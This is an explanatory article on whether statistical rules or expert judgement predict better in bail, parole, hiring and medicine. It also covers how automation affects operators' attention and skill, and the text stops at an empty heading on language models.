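# Algorithms and expert judgement in high-stakes decisions, and what automation does to operators' skill

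## Two questions about people and automated decisions

Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have long compared the decisions of trained professionals with the output of statistical formulas. The best-known early text in this field is Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have followed what happens to pilots, clinicians and plant operators once automation does most of their task. Both groups study professionals who remain accountable for decisions that a machine partly makes.

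In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge sees each arrested person at a first hearing and chooses between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail, which the person must pay to go free. During a trial that Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analyse in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, the judge received the output of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for a random subset of hearings. The PSA assigns points based on nine facts about the person's age, current charge and record, as APPR's *How the PSA Works* explains. Only four of these facts add points for missing court: a pending charge, any earlier conviction, a missed court date in the past two years, and an older missed date. The PSA converts the totals into two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, plus a yes-or-no flag for violence. A local formula then converts these results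 into a recommendation of signature bond or cash bail.

The judge is free to ignore the tool's recommendation. California Courts' leaflet *The Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* states that "The final decision will always be made by a judge." In Dane County the judge departed from the recommendation in about a quarter of the cases where it was provided, usually to be more lenient. Researchers call this an override. Judges without a score sometimes have little other information. Before the tool came to Utah, judges there had a police account of the arrest but no criminal history, and many relied on a list of bail amounts by charge, according to Utah Courts' *Utah Public Safety Assessment Frequently Asked Questions*.

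An airline pilot works under a different arrangement, watching while the autopilot flies. Pilots at three large airlines flew by hand for less than five minutes of an average flight, according to flight data in RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from the aviation safety group for the Americas. When the autopilot fails or disconnects, the pilot has to fly by hand. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation regulator, warns that continuous use of automation does not maintain the skill this requires. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), from the American regulator, raised the same concern after an analysis of flight data found an increase in manual handling errors. Both agencies also credit automation with making flying safer, and neither asks airlines to stop using it.

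The bail hearing raises the question of whether expert judgement or a mechanical rule makes better decisions. Expert judgement is a conclusion that a trained person reaches by weighing the information in their head (older texts call it clinical judgement, even outside medicine). A mechanical rule is a fixed procedure that turns recorded data into a prediction or decision, such as the PSA or a machine-learning model with millions of parameters. The cockpit raises the question of whether the person who stays responsible keeps paying attention and can still do the job.

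Making an automated rule more accurate can erode the skill of the person who checks it. Suppose a rule errs in one case out of ten. A professional who checks its output finds mistakes every day and has good reason to keep checking. If the rule errs once in a thousand cases, weeks may pass without a mistake, checking starts to look like wasted effort, and the professional rarely does the task unaided. The organisation still relies on that person to handle the one case the rule gets wrong, which may well be harder than the other 999. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about industrial automation in 1983. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), an economic study of the problem, adds that most research treats the loss of skill as a by-product of automation, even though a firm can control it.

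The argument describes a tendency, and people may not behave as it assumes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) considers the objection that users will adapt, as they did when they learned how far to trust search engines. It answers that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, while an AI agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as a plan unfolds. Evidence from the courts is harder to reconcile with the argument. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores in criminal justice, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) find no sign that judges rely on the scores too much, and they cite a study in which the influence of the advice shrank over time. A judge who pays little attention to a score will not lose skill by relying on it. How much professionals rely on a rule therefore has to be measured separately in each field.

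Relying on automation can lead to two problems of attention, complacency and automation bias. Complacency means checking an automated system less closely than its actual reliability warrants. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation, or treating the absence of one as a sign that nothing is wrong, when other available information shows otherwise. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which correct alerts from prescribing software cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. Some participants missed dangerous prescriptions because no alert appeared (an error of omission), and others acted on false alerts (an error of commission). Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that both occur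 in experts as well as novices.

The other two terms concern skill. Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a tool now does the task. Never-skilling is the failure to learn a skill because the learner had the tool from the start. Lenharo (2026) reports an example of each in *Is AI ruining our skills?*. A group of accountants had used an automated system for more than a decade, and when it was taken away they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. In a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic, 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant, and then took a quiz on what they had learned. The assisted half averaged 50% and the rest 67%. One session can't show the effect of a career without practice, but the gap is what never-skilling would look like at its start. Medical writers sometimes add mis-skilling, in which a tool's errors become part of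 the clinician's own later reasoning (Greengrass, 2026, *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*).

Lapses of attention and losses of skill need separate tests. When the autopilot disconnects, a pilot who flies very well by hand can fail to notice, and one who notices at once can still fly badly.

### Three comparisons

Much of the disagreement in this field comes from people answering different questions. Some compare the algorithm alone with the expert alone. Others compare the expert using the algorithm with the expert working without it. Still others compare the same expert's unaided performance before and after a period of using the algorithm.

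Giving experts a rule that outperforms them does not necessarily improve their decisions. In an invented example, a rule gives the right yes-or-no recommendation in 80 cases out of 100, and an expert overrides it in 20. If the rule was wrong in 15 of those 20 cases, the overrides correct 15 errors and introduce 5, so the expert and the rule together get 90 cases right. If it was wrong in only 5, they get 70 right, which is worse than the rule alone and may be no better than the expert did without it. The rule is equally accurate in both scenarios, so the difference comes from how well the expert chooses which cases to override. That depends partly on private information, meaning facts that the expert can see but the algorithm's data do not contain.

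Dyevre and Shahvaroughi draw the same distinction for courts. A score that predicts reoffending may not outperform judges, and one that does may still not improve their decisions. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the score to the judge did not significantly change the rate of wrong decisions. They also found that following it mechanically would have done worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. These findings cover one instrument in one county, and a better rule could reverse them.

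Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 measurements from 420 papers across many fields on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 of a standard deviation. But in the 171 measurements that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two by an average of 0.35 of a standard deviation. The same three researchers had found this pattern with mostly older systems in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). They used "augmentation" for an improvement on the human alone, which is common, and "synergy" for an improvement on both the human and the AI, which is absent on average. Results vary so widely between experiments that neither average predicts much about a particular hospital or court.

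None of the averages from those experiments measure people's skill once the AI is gone, which Vaccaro and colleagues list as a limitation. A study in Poland examined this in experienced endoscopists. Before an AI tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. After it arrived, they found one in 22.4% of the procedures done without the tool. Critics dispute that this shows lost skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection and that only nineteen doctors took part. Whichever reading is right, a tool could improve detection while in use but make doctors worse at detection without it. A trial that compared only assisted and unassisted doctors on the day would miss that loss.

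### Measuring accuracy

Claims about whether people or algorithms decide better rest on a few statistics. In an invented example, a rule sorts 100 defendants, all of them released, into three bands by their risk of missing their court date.

| Risk band | Predicted risk | Defendants | Missed court | Appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Medium | 20% | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| High | 40% | 25 | 10 | 15 |
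| All | | 100 | 20 | 80 |

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs, here 20%. Suppose the court treats the high band as a prediction that the person will miss court. The 15 people in that band who appeared are false positives, and the 10 people in the lower bands who missed court are false negatives. Sensitivity is the share of people who missed court whom the rule flagged, here 10 out of 20, or 50%. Specificity is the share of people who appeared whom the rule did not flag, here 65 out of 80, or 81%.

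Simple accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is 75%. A rule predicting that everyone would appear would be 80% accurate but useless, so researchers distrust simple accuracy when the base rate is low.

The court could also flag the medium band. The rule would then catch 15 of the 20 people who missed court, raising sensitivity to 75%, but it would produce 35 false positives, lowering specificity to 56%. Statistics alone can't determine the right cut-off, because it depends on how bad it is to jail someone who would have come back, compared with releasing someone who would not.

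Researchers use the area under the curve, or AUC, to compare rules without choosing a cut-off. Pairing each of the 20 people who missed court with each of the 80 who appeared gives 1,600 pairs. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the rule gave the higher risk to the person who missed court, with a tie counting as half. In the table, the rule ranks 875 pairs correctly and ties on 475, so the AUC is (875 + 237.5) / 1,600, or about 0.70. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking would score 1. Real tools perform similarly to this invented one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial instruments, including the PSA, with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73.

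A rule is calibrated if its predicted risks match the observed frequencies. This one is, since 10%, 20% and 40% of the people in the three bands missed court, as it predicted. If it had predicted 20%, 40% and 80%, the ranking and the AUC would be the same, but a judge who read "80%" would think the risk was twice as high as it is. Few validation studies of criminal-justice tools report calibration.

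The table also gives an outcome for every defendant, which courts rarely have. If a judge had jailed everyone in the high band, the records would include outcomes for only 75 defendants, 10 of whom missed a court date. The base rate would appear to be 13%, and nobody could check the 40%. This is the problem of selective labels, in which the decision itself prevents anyone from observing some of the outcomes.

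A similar difficulty arises in medicine. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. It resembles sensitivity, but nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma to find. If 40% did, a doctor who finds one in 71% of those patients has a detection rate of 28.4%. If only 31.5% of the next group have an adenoma, the rate falls to 22.4% with no change in the doctor's skill. These base rates are made up, but they show why the critics of the Polish study care so much about who the patients were.

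### Kinds of evidence

Theory can show under what conditions a fixed rule should beat a person, though not how often those conditions hold. Studies that give experts and rules the same case files compare them most directly, but leave out anything the expert would have noticed in person. Court records show how judges decide under real pressure, but which outcomes can be observed depends on what the judges decided, a problem known as selective labels. Randomised trials are the best test of whether advice improves decisions, although to detect a loss of skill a trial has to follow people for a long time and then take the advice away. In the laboratory, researchers can set how often the automation fails and so establish what makes attention lapse, but the volunteers usually have little at stake. Simulators can put working pilots through failures too dangerous to stage in the air. Accident investigations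 reconstruct in detail how a crew lost control, but they cannot count the flights that equally rusty crews landed safely. Surveys reach far more pilots, though they record only what those pilots believe about their own skill. Before-and-after studies in clinics come closest to observing deskilling in practising doctors, but anything else that changed in the clinic over the same months can produce the same results.

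## Why a fixed rule can predict better than an expert

Meehl's 1954 book compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a forecast, using a formula and using intuitive judgement. A psychiatrist's impression can go into a formula as a rating, and a test score can go into an intuitive judgement, so the comparison concerns only the method of combining the facts. In *Wanted—A Good Cookbook*, Meehl (1956) described the usual method as handing the test data to "that rusty digital computer in our heads" and waiting for a description of the patient to emerge.

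### The argument from averages

In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025), the computer scientist Benjamin Recht gives a short argument for why the formula should do better. Suppose 100 prisoners have identical facts recorded in their files, and 70 of them reoffend after release. Because nothing in the files distinguishes them, a forecaster has to give each the same probability of reoffending, p. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for reoffending, 0 for not), so lower is better.

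Write q for the share who reoffend. Each of them contributes (1 − p)² to the average and everyone else contributes p², which gives

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term is the same for every forecast, and the term before it falls to zero when p equals q. The best forecast is therefore the group's outcome rate, here 0.7, and its expected score is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21.

Giving everyone the same answer is also best under other scores. If the forecaster has to answer yes or no and the score counts correct answers, it is best to answer "yes" for all 100 people, which is right 70% of the time. Answering "yes" for 70 people picked at random and "no" for the rest, to match the 70% rate, would be right only 58% of the time on average.

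Now take an expert whose forecasts for these prisoners also average 0.7 but vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, for reasons unrelated to who reoffends. The expert might say 0.9 for half of them and 0.5 for the other half, depending on the time of day. The variance of the forecasts, 0.2² or 0.04, adds to the score and raises it to 0.25. Someone who knew nothing about the prisoners and said 0.5 for everyone would also score 0.25, so the expert's inconsistency cancels the whole benefit of getting the group's average right.

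The result changes if the variation contains information. Suppose the half rated 0.9 reoffend 90% of the time, and the half rated 0.5 reoffend 50% of the time. The expert then scores 0.17 and beats the constant forecast. If the true rates are 80% and 60%, the expert scores 0.21 and ties with it. An expert can therefore exaggerate the differences between people by up to a factor of two before the constant forecast does better. Recht's proof excludes this possibility because it assumes that people with the same recorded data get the same forecast. Algebra alone can't show whether a particular expert's variation contains information.

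A working rule also has to estimate q from earlier cases. This is reasonable only while new cases resemble the old ones, and rules do lose accuracy over time and between places. The rule also needs enough earlier cases, and Grove and Meehl (1996) point out in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that ten yes-or-no facts divide people into 1,024 groups. Their example is the chance that Meehl, then 75, would die within a year. His damaged heart valve raised it, his daily five-mile walk lowered it, and an enlarged heart chamber raised it. Each figure was a correct frequency for some group of men. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest group that still has enough cases for a stable rate, but stability is a matter of degree. Many rules avoid the problem by weighting each fact and adding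 up the results.

### Models of judges

Psychologists compare an expert's weights with the best available ones by using the lens model, which Kenneth Hammond and two colleagues put into equations in 1964. In this picture the recorded facts, or cues, sit like a lens between the judge and the outcome. A researcher fits two weighted sums to the same cues, one to predict the outcome and one to predict the judge's own forecasts. The judge's accuracy, measured as the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, then splits into two parts:

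accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²).

- Rₑ measures how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome.
- Rₛ measures how well a weighted sum predicts the judge. It falls when the judge is inconsistent, and also when the judge responds to patterns that a sum can't express.
- G is the correlation between the two weighted sums, so it is high when the judge's weights work much like the best ones.
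- C measures whether the rest of the judge's thinking picks up anything real that the weighted sum of the cues misses.

Suppose the researcher now replaces the judge with the weighted sum that imitates them. Rₛ becomes 1 and the second part disappears, leaving G × Rₑ. The weighted sum is perfectly consistent but lacks whatever insight into patterns the judge had. Which matters more is an empirical question, and Goldberg (1970) answered it for one diagnostic task in *Man Versus Model of Man*.

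Meehl asked 29 clinical psychologists to rate 861 psychiatric patients, from least to most likely to be psychotic rather than neurotic, using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. He chose this task because clinicians believed the diagnosis depended on the pattern of scores, which a simple sum ought to miss. Goldberg later fitted a weighted sum of the scores to each psychologist's ratings, without using the actual diagnoses. Of the 29 models, 25 predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists whose ratings they were fitted to. (Grove and Meehl report that all 29 did, but that was true only for patients from one of the seven hospitals and clinics.) When Goldberg fitted the models on a seventh of the patients and tested them on the rest, 79% of them still predicted better than their psychologists.

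According to the equation, the improvement came from consistency. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46 and Rₛ was 0.77, so weighing and adding contributed about 0.24 to an accuracy of 0.28, and everything else contributed a little under 0.05. The model lacked this second contribution, but its full consistency (Rₛ = 1) raised the first from 0.24 to 0.31.

That is a small gain, though Grove and Meehl cite a count of 15 studies that also found it in other tasks. Goldberg blamed the inconsistency on boredom, fatigue, illness and distraction, and another of his results fits this explanation. Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient gave an accuracy of 0.35, better than the typical model. Replacing the average with a model of the average did not help, because averaging had already cancelled most of the noise.

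The psychologists in Goldberg's data seem to have had a little real insight into patterns, but it helped their accuracy less than their inconsistency hurt it. C averaged 0.08 across all the patients and was above zero in six of the seven samples. These results don't quite support *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993), which states that what people might call intuition, the part of judgement beyond weighing and adding, has no relation to accuracy.

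### Equal and random weights

Goldberg's result suggests that experts have a sound policy but apply it unevenly. If so, the weights experts use should predict better than arbitrary ones. The psychologist Robyn Dawes reports a test of this in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). An improper linear model is a weighted sum whose weights nobody has optimised. Dawes and a colleague put all the cues on a common scale, then drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each task. They fixed only the signs, so that, for example, a higher test score always counted in a student's favour. The table gives the correlation between forecasts and outcomes in five tasks.

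| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Optimised weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
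| Invented values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Random weights did at least as well as the judges in every task, and better than the models of the judges in three of the five. Equal weights did better than both the judges and the models in every task. Some of the comparisons rest on few cases. For example, the 0.19 for the admissions committee in the fourth row is based on only 23 students.

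Weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same cues tend to rank people in a similar order. Take two uncorrelated cues, X and Y, measured on the same scale. X + 2Y gives more weight to Y and 2X + Y gives more to X, yet the two sums correlate at 0.8. Real cues often overlap (students with good grades tend to have good test scores), which raises the correlation further. Optimised weights are better in principle, but they have to be estimated, and Dawes says this takes 15 to 20 cases per cue before they outperform equal weights. The student-grade tasks had 90 students and ten cues, or nine students per cue. The diagnostic task had 861 patients and 11 cues, or about 78 patients per cue, and there the optimised weights did much better than equal weights.

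The test changes how Goldberg's finding about consistency should be interpreted. The judges' own weights added little to the signs, which almost anyone could have supplied, so most of the improvement came from applying some reasonable set of weights the same way every time. The exception is the ellipse task, where models of the judges beat random weights. How the cues are prepared also matters. In a 1976 study, 77% of bank loan officers predicted bankruptcies better than models of their own judgements did. After Goldberg rescaled the financial ratios, many of which had very lopsided distributions, 72% of the models did better than the officers.

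In Dawes's view, experts are still essential for deciding what to look at and coding it. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then fatal. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula combining the features they had recorded did. Sometimes choosing the cues is nearly the whole task. One of Dawes's rules for predicting marital happiness subtracts how often a couple argue from how often they make love. Among 42 couples, only 2 of the 30 happy ones argued more often than they made love, while all 12 unhappy ones did.

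### What an expert can add

Meehl also supplied the best-known example in favour of human judgement. A formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday night, but someone who knows that he has just broken his leg rightly lowers the forecast almost to zero. No sensible formula includes broken legs, because they are so rare. Grove and Meehl concede that many different rare facts, each too unusual to include, could together affect a sizeable share of cases.

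They reply that a broken leg is an unusually easy exception, because anyone can see the cast and people agree on what the injury prevents. A parole board member who believes that a prisoner has had a change of heart may be wrong about the change, and may also be wrong that such changes prevent crime.

The broken leg is an example of private information, which seems to have made a difference in medicine. Dawes and colleagues list a few studies in which doctors predicted better than a formula, and in two of them the doctors had seen the patients. One compared APACHE-II, a scoring system for critically ill patients, with the forecasts of a specialist who had taken each patient's history and examined them. Dawes and colleagues propose recording what the doctor noticed and adding it to the formula, and they note that the next version, APACHE-III, predicted survival to discharge better than doctors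 did. This works for signs that recur often enough for someone to collect them, but not for rare events like the broken leg.

Experts have a stronger case when a question has no fixed list of possible answers. Whether a parolee will reoffend is a yes-or-no question, but what might keep that parolee out of trouble is open-ended. According to Recht, Meehl thought clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions and limited his claim for fixed rules to questions with a few possible outcomes and machine-readable data. The data restriction has loosened since 1954. Recht notes that language models can now process detailed health records.

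### When an override helps

On a yes-or-no forecast, the condition for a useful override is simple. Suppose an expert follows a rule except in k cases, and is right in a share h of those. The overrides correct hk errors and introduce (1 − h)k new ones, so the number of correct forecasts changes by

hk − (1 − h)k = (2h − 1)k,

which is positive only if h is more than one half. If the score is simple accuracy, overrides help when they are right more often than not.

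In yes-or-no decisions, an expert who overrides a rule improves accuracy only if the rule is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. If the rule is right 80% of the time, overrides picked at random would be right 20% of the time. To break even, the expert has to find cases in which the rule's error rate is two and a half times its average. If the rule is right 95% of the time, the error rate in those cases has to be ten times the average. The expert therefore has to know more about where a rule fails when the rule is more accurate.

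Grove and Meehl argue that if experts were right more often than not when they departed from a rule, they would outperform it overall. In nearly all the studies Grove and Meehl collected, experts did not outperform the rule, so their departures from it can't usually be right. But this shows only that the departures, taken together, don't improve accuracy. Grove and Meehl explain that this matters because some departures are deliberate exceptions and others are lapses in weighing the ordinary facts.

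Suppose an expert disagrees with a rule in 20 cases out of 100. Five are deliberate exceptions, and the expert is right in four of them. The other 15 are lapses, and the expert is right in five. The expert therefore gets 9 right and 11 wrong, or two fewer correct forecasts than the rule. An expert who made only the deliberate exceptions would get three more right than the rule, while one who was forbidden to make them but still had the lapses would get five fewer. A study that reported only overall accuracy would show that the expert was slightly worse than the rule, but not that the deliberate exceptions helped. Grove and Meehl suggest that experts should generally defer to the rule and set a high threshold for departing from it. In 1996 they knew of no study that had examined the question.

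People may find it hard to keep to a high threshold for overriding a rule. Dawes and colleagues describe an experiment that gave volunteers a rule for guessing which candidate had won a baseball award, and told them truthfully that it was right 70% of the time. Always following it would have given 14 correct answers. Volunteers averaged fewer than 14 whether they knew a lot about baseball or a little, and the knowledgeable group did worse, apparently because they used the rule less. The volunteers' careers did not depend on their answers, and Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had tried this kind of test in only a few settings.

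### Does the choice of metric decide the contest?

Recht argues that the competition between experts and rules was never quite fair, because when forecasts are judged by their average score, the best procedure is mathematically bound to be a statistical one. He calls this metrical determinism and says statistical rules are more accurate than intuition "almost by definition".

The proof is sound, but it covers less than that phrase suggests. It identifies the best possible rule for a given set of data, and nobody has that rule in practice. A sum with random weights is far from optimal, so the proof gives no reason to expect it to match trained judges. That it matched or beat them in all five of Dawes's tasks is an empirical finding about people, and it could have come out differently. An expert with private information can still beat the rule on average score, as the invented expert did with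 0.17 against the rule's 0.21. In most of the studies that Grove and Meehl collected, the experts had more information than the formula.

Two critics of Dawes argued that a correlation does not account for some mistakes being worse than others. He replied that a graduate school with a fixed number of places only needs to rank its applicants, which a correlation measures well, and that the critics had not named any weighting of mistakes under which the judges would predict better than the rule. The point about ranking suits admissions better than bail, where a judge has to make a yes-or-no decision about each person.

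How often an override must be right to be worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of error is. If failing to detain someone who goes on to commit a violent crime is four times as bad as detaining someone needlessly, an override from release to detention is worthwhile when it is right more than one time in five. But a rule can apply the same weighting by recommending detention for anyone whose risk is above 20%. Unequal harms favour the expert only if they differ from person to person in ways that nobody records.

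Recht's more serious complaint is that doctors and trial judges often consider benefits that no outcome measure includes, and that the person affected by a decision cares more about their own case than about the average. Grove and Meehl have a good answer to the second point. They imagine a prisoner who is forced to play Russian roulette and can choose between a revolver with one live round and a revolver with five. The prisoner would be foolish to ignore the odds, even though they will play only once. This answer does not address the unmeasured benefits. If a court records only missed hearings and new arrests, a judge who releases someone so that they can keep their job gets no credit for it, however those records are averaged.

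A good forecast is also different from a good decision. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his online notebook *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004, since updated), endorses an objection by the legal scholar Sonja Starr that the risk that a person will reoffend under present conditions differs from the effect of a given sentence on that risk. Grove and Meehl answer a similar objection by arguing that anyone who chooses an intervention is implicitly predicting what it will do. They are right, but the choice depends on comparing what would happen under each option, and a rule can forecast reoffending very well without making that comparison.

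Meehl anticipated that experts would insist a particular case is different. He proposed recording each time they claim an exception, or say they are surer than usual, and later checking how often they turn out to be correct. If the experts do worse than the actuarial table even in these cases, there is no reason to listen to them, and so "always the actuary will have the final word". The test is fair, since it could also show that an expert was right. It doesn't depend on how the expert arrived at the exception or whether anyone can explain it.

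Keeping such a record can be difficult when exceptions are rare. If an expert claims ten exceptions a year and is right about seven, someone guessing by coin toss would do at least as well 17% of the time. After four years at the same rate, with 28 right out of 40, that probability falls below 1%. The record also needs outcomes, but when a judge jails someone the tool would have released, nobody can observe what that person would have done if released (the selective labels problem).

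## Studies that give experts and rules the same cases

In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois Parole Board to predict which prisoners would break parole. He picked 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job. He gave each man one point for every factor in his favour and added up the points. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

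Burgess also compared the score with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists on 1,000 men who had come before the board. In the figures Recht gives from the 1928 report, 85% of the men the first psychiatrist expected to keep parole kept it, and 30% of those the psychiatrist expected to violate it did. The second psychiatrist's figures were 80% and 51%. A cut-off of ten points on the score gave 86% and 51%, so it did at least as well as either psychiatrist on both counts. The cut-off also classified every man, while the psychiatrists could avoid hard cases by calling them uncertain. About half of the men it classified as likely violators still kept their parole.

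Meehl's 1954 book gathered about a dozen more comparisons of this kind. In Recht's summary, Meehl concluded that statistical prediction would never be worse than clinical prediction. In 1986 Meehl said he knew of no other controversy in social science with so many varied studies "coming out so uniformly in the same direction". But counting wins doesn't measure their size, and a rule that is only one percentage point more accurate than a psychiatrist may not be worth adopting.

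### How large the difference is

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis by William Grove and four colleagues, pooled the results of 136 studies to compare clinicians' predictions with those of mechanical rules. In each study, both had predicted the same thing about people's health or behaviour.

The studies reported accuracy in different units, so Grove and colleagues first had to put them on one scale. Where a study gave the share of correct answers, p, they took the arcsine of √p for each method and subtracted the clinicians' value from the rule's. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a few points make more difference. A rule that is right 60% of the time against the clinicians' 50% has an effect size of 0.10, and so does a rule that is right 95% of the time against 90%. Correlations went through a similar transformation. Any difference smaller than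 0.1 in either direction counted as a tie. (Recht puts the margin at about five percentage points, but that is right only when both methods are already very accurate. For most studies it was nine or ten.)

By this standard 63 studies favoured the rule, 65 were ties and eight favoured the clinicians. On average the rules were about 10% more accurate. In other analyses of the same studies, the rule was clearly ahead in 33% to 47% of them and the clinicians in 6% to 16%. The eight exceptions refute the claim that clinicians "never" beat the rule, though Grove and Meehl attribute them to chance and to clinicians having more data than the formula.

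The most common result was a tie, and whether a tie justifies switching to a rule depends on the money and time involved. If a points score does as well as a psychiatrist, a parole board can use the score and free the psychiatrist for other work. A hospital that would have to buy software and retrain its staff could reasonably change nothing.

The rules' advantage varied little with the task, the clinicians' profession or their years of experience. It was larger in studies where the data included an interview, though most clinicians would expect the opposite. A vivid impression of a person may distract clinicians from duller facts that predict better. But interviews were not assigned at random across the studies, and clinicians may simply predict badly on the kinds of tasks that involve interviews.

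Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) limited their review, *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, to predictions by mental health practitioners. Of the 48 comparisons in their strictest selection, 52% favoured the statistical method, 38% were about even and 10% favoured the practitioner. They estimated that statistical methods improved accuracy by 13%. The two reviews draw on much of the same older literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviews would be.

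The gap seems to be larger in hiring. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, pooled 25 samples from 17 studies. With one partial exception, the experts had all the information the rules used. Because weights predict better for the group they were fitted to than for a new one, the researchers also lowered the rules' scores to what a new group would probably show. The rules' forecasts of job performance still correlated 0.44 with the outcome, against 0.28 for the experts' forecasts, an improvement of more than 50%. The rules predicted better even when the experts knew the job and the organisation well.

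The hiring results have two limitations. First, employers can measure performance only among the people they hire, who vary less than the full pool of applicants, and this lowers every correlation. Kuncel and colleagues could not correct for this and think their figures are too low. Second, the studies often measured performance by supervisors' ratings, so part of the rule's advantage was in predicting another person's opinion.

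### Doctors and diagnostic rules

Rules do less well against doctors who are diagnosing a specific condition. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, found 31 studies of 13 conditions, with 46 comparisons between a rule and clinical judgement. They measured missed diagnoses separately from how many patients each method cleared of disease, rather than using a single accuracy figure.

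In 36 of the 46 comparisons, the rule and the doctors missed a similar proportion of diagnoses. In nine of those 36, the rule raised fewer false alarms, which makes it the better method. In eight comparisons the rule missed more diagnoses, and fewer false alarms offset this in only two of them. In the remaining two comparisons, the rule missed fewer diagnoses but raised more false alarms.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients with chest pain have a blood clot in the lung. The doctors send 600 patients for a scan and miss two clots. A rule sends 400 and misses six. The rule is right about 688 patients and the doctors about 496, so the rule would look much better in a review that counted correct answers. But the rule avoids 196 unnecessary scans and misses four more clots, or 49 scans avoided per extra missed clot, and many doctors would not accept that trade. Sanders and colleagues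 think most of the differences they found came from how readily each side classed a patient as possibly sick, with neither side better at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

Some of the disagreement with Grove's review may therefore come from how each review counted errors. Some could also come from information that only the doctor has, such as how ill a patient looks. In Grove's review, though, meeting the person did not seem to help the experts. Perhaps a physical examination yields better evidence about a clot than an interview does about future behaviour, but we can't tell from the reviews.

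### Lay people against a risk score

The experts in all these studies had training, which raises the question of how much the training contributed. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested people without training in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018). They recruited volunteers online and showed each one short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, giving sex, age, the charge and the criminal record. The volunteers guessed whether each defendant would be arrested again within two years. Each volunteer received a small payment, plus a bonus for high accuracy.

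The average volunteer was right 62% of the time. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use, was right 65% of the time on the same defendants. When Dressel and Farid used the majority vote of the 20 people who had judged each defendant, accuracy rose to 67%, probably because pooling cancelled out individual inconsistency, as it did for Goldberg's psychologists. A formula with two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, also did about as well as COMPAS, so the similar scores reflect COMPAS's limits as much as the volunteers' ability.

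In *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (2020), Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result. Dressel and Farid had told the volunteers after every guess whether it was correct, but a judge who releases someone may wait months to learn what happened, or never learn. When Lin and colleagues withheld the feedback, people fell further behind the algorithms. Algorithms also outperformed people on three other datasets, and when the descriptions contained more risk factors.

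Feedback helped most with predicting violent crime, for which police rearrested only about 11% of the defendants. Volunteers with feedback were right 83% of the time, compared with only 60% for those without it. The algorithm was right 89% of the time, no better than answering "no" for everybody. The feedback probably taught volunteers mainly that violent rearrest is rare. Someone who has not learned this will wrongly predict rearrest far too often, even if they can tell the riskier defendants from the safer ones.

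So the parity that Dressel and Farid found depends on a condition that courtrooms lack. But neither experiment tested judges, who have seen thousands of defendants. Judges may have a better idea of the base rate than online volunteers, or a worse one if they mainly remember the defendants who come back.

### Language models and open-ended diagnosis

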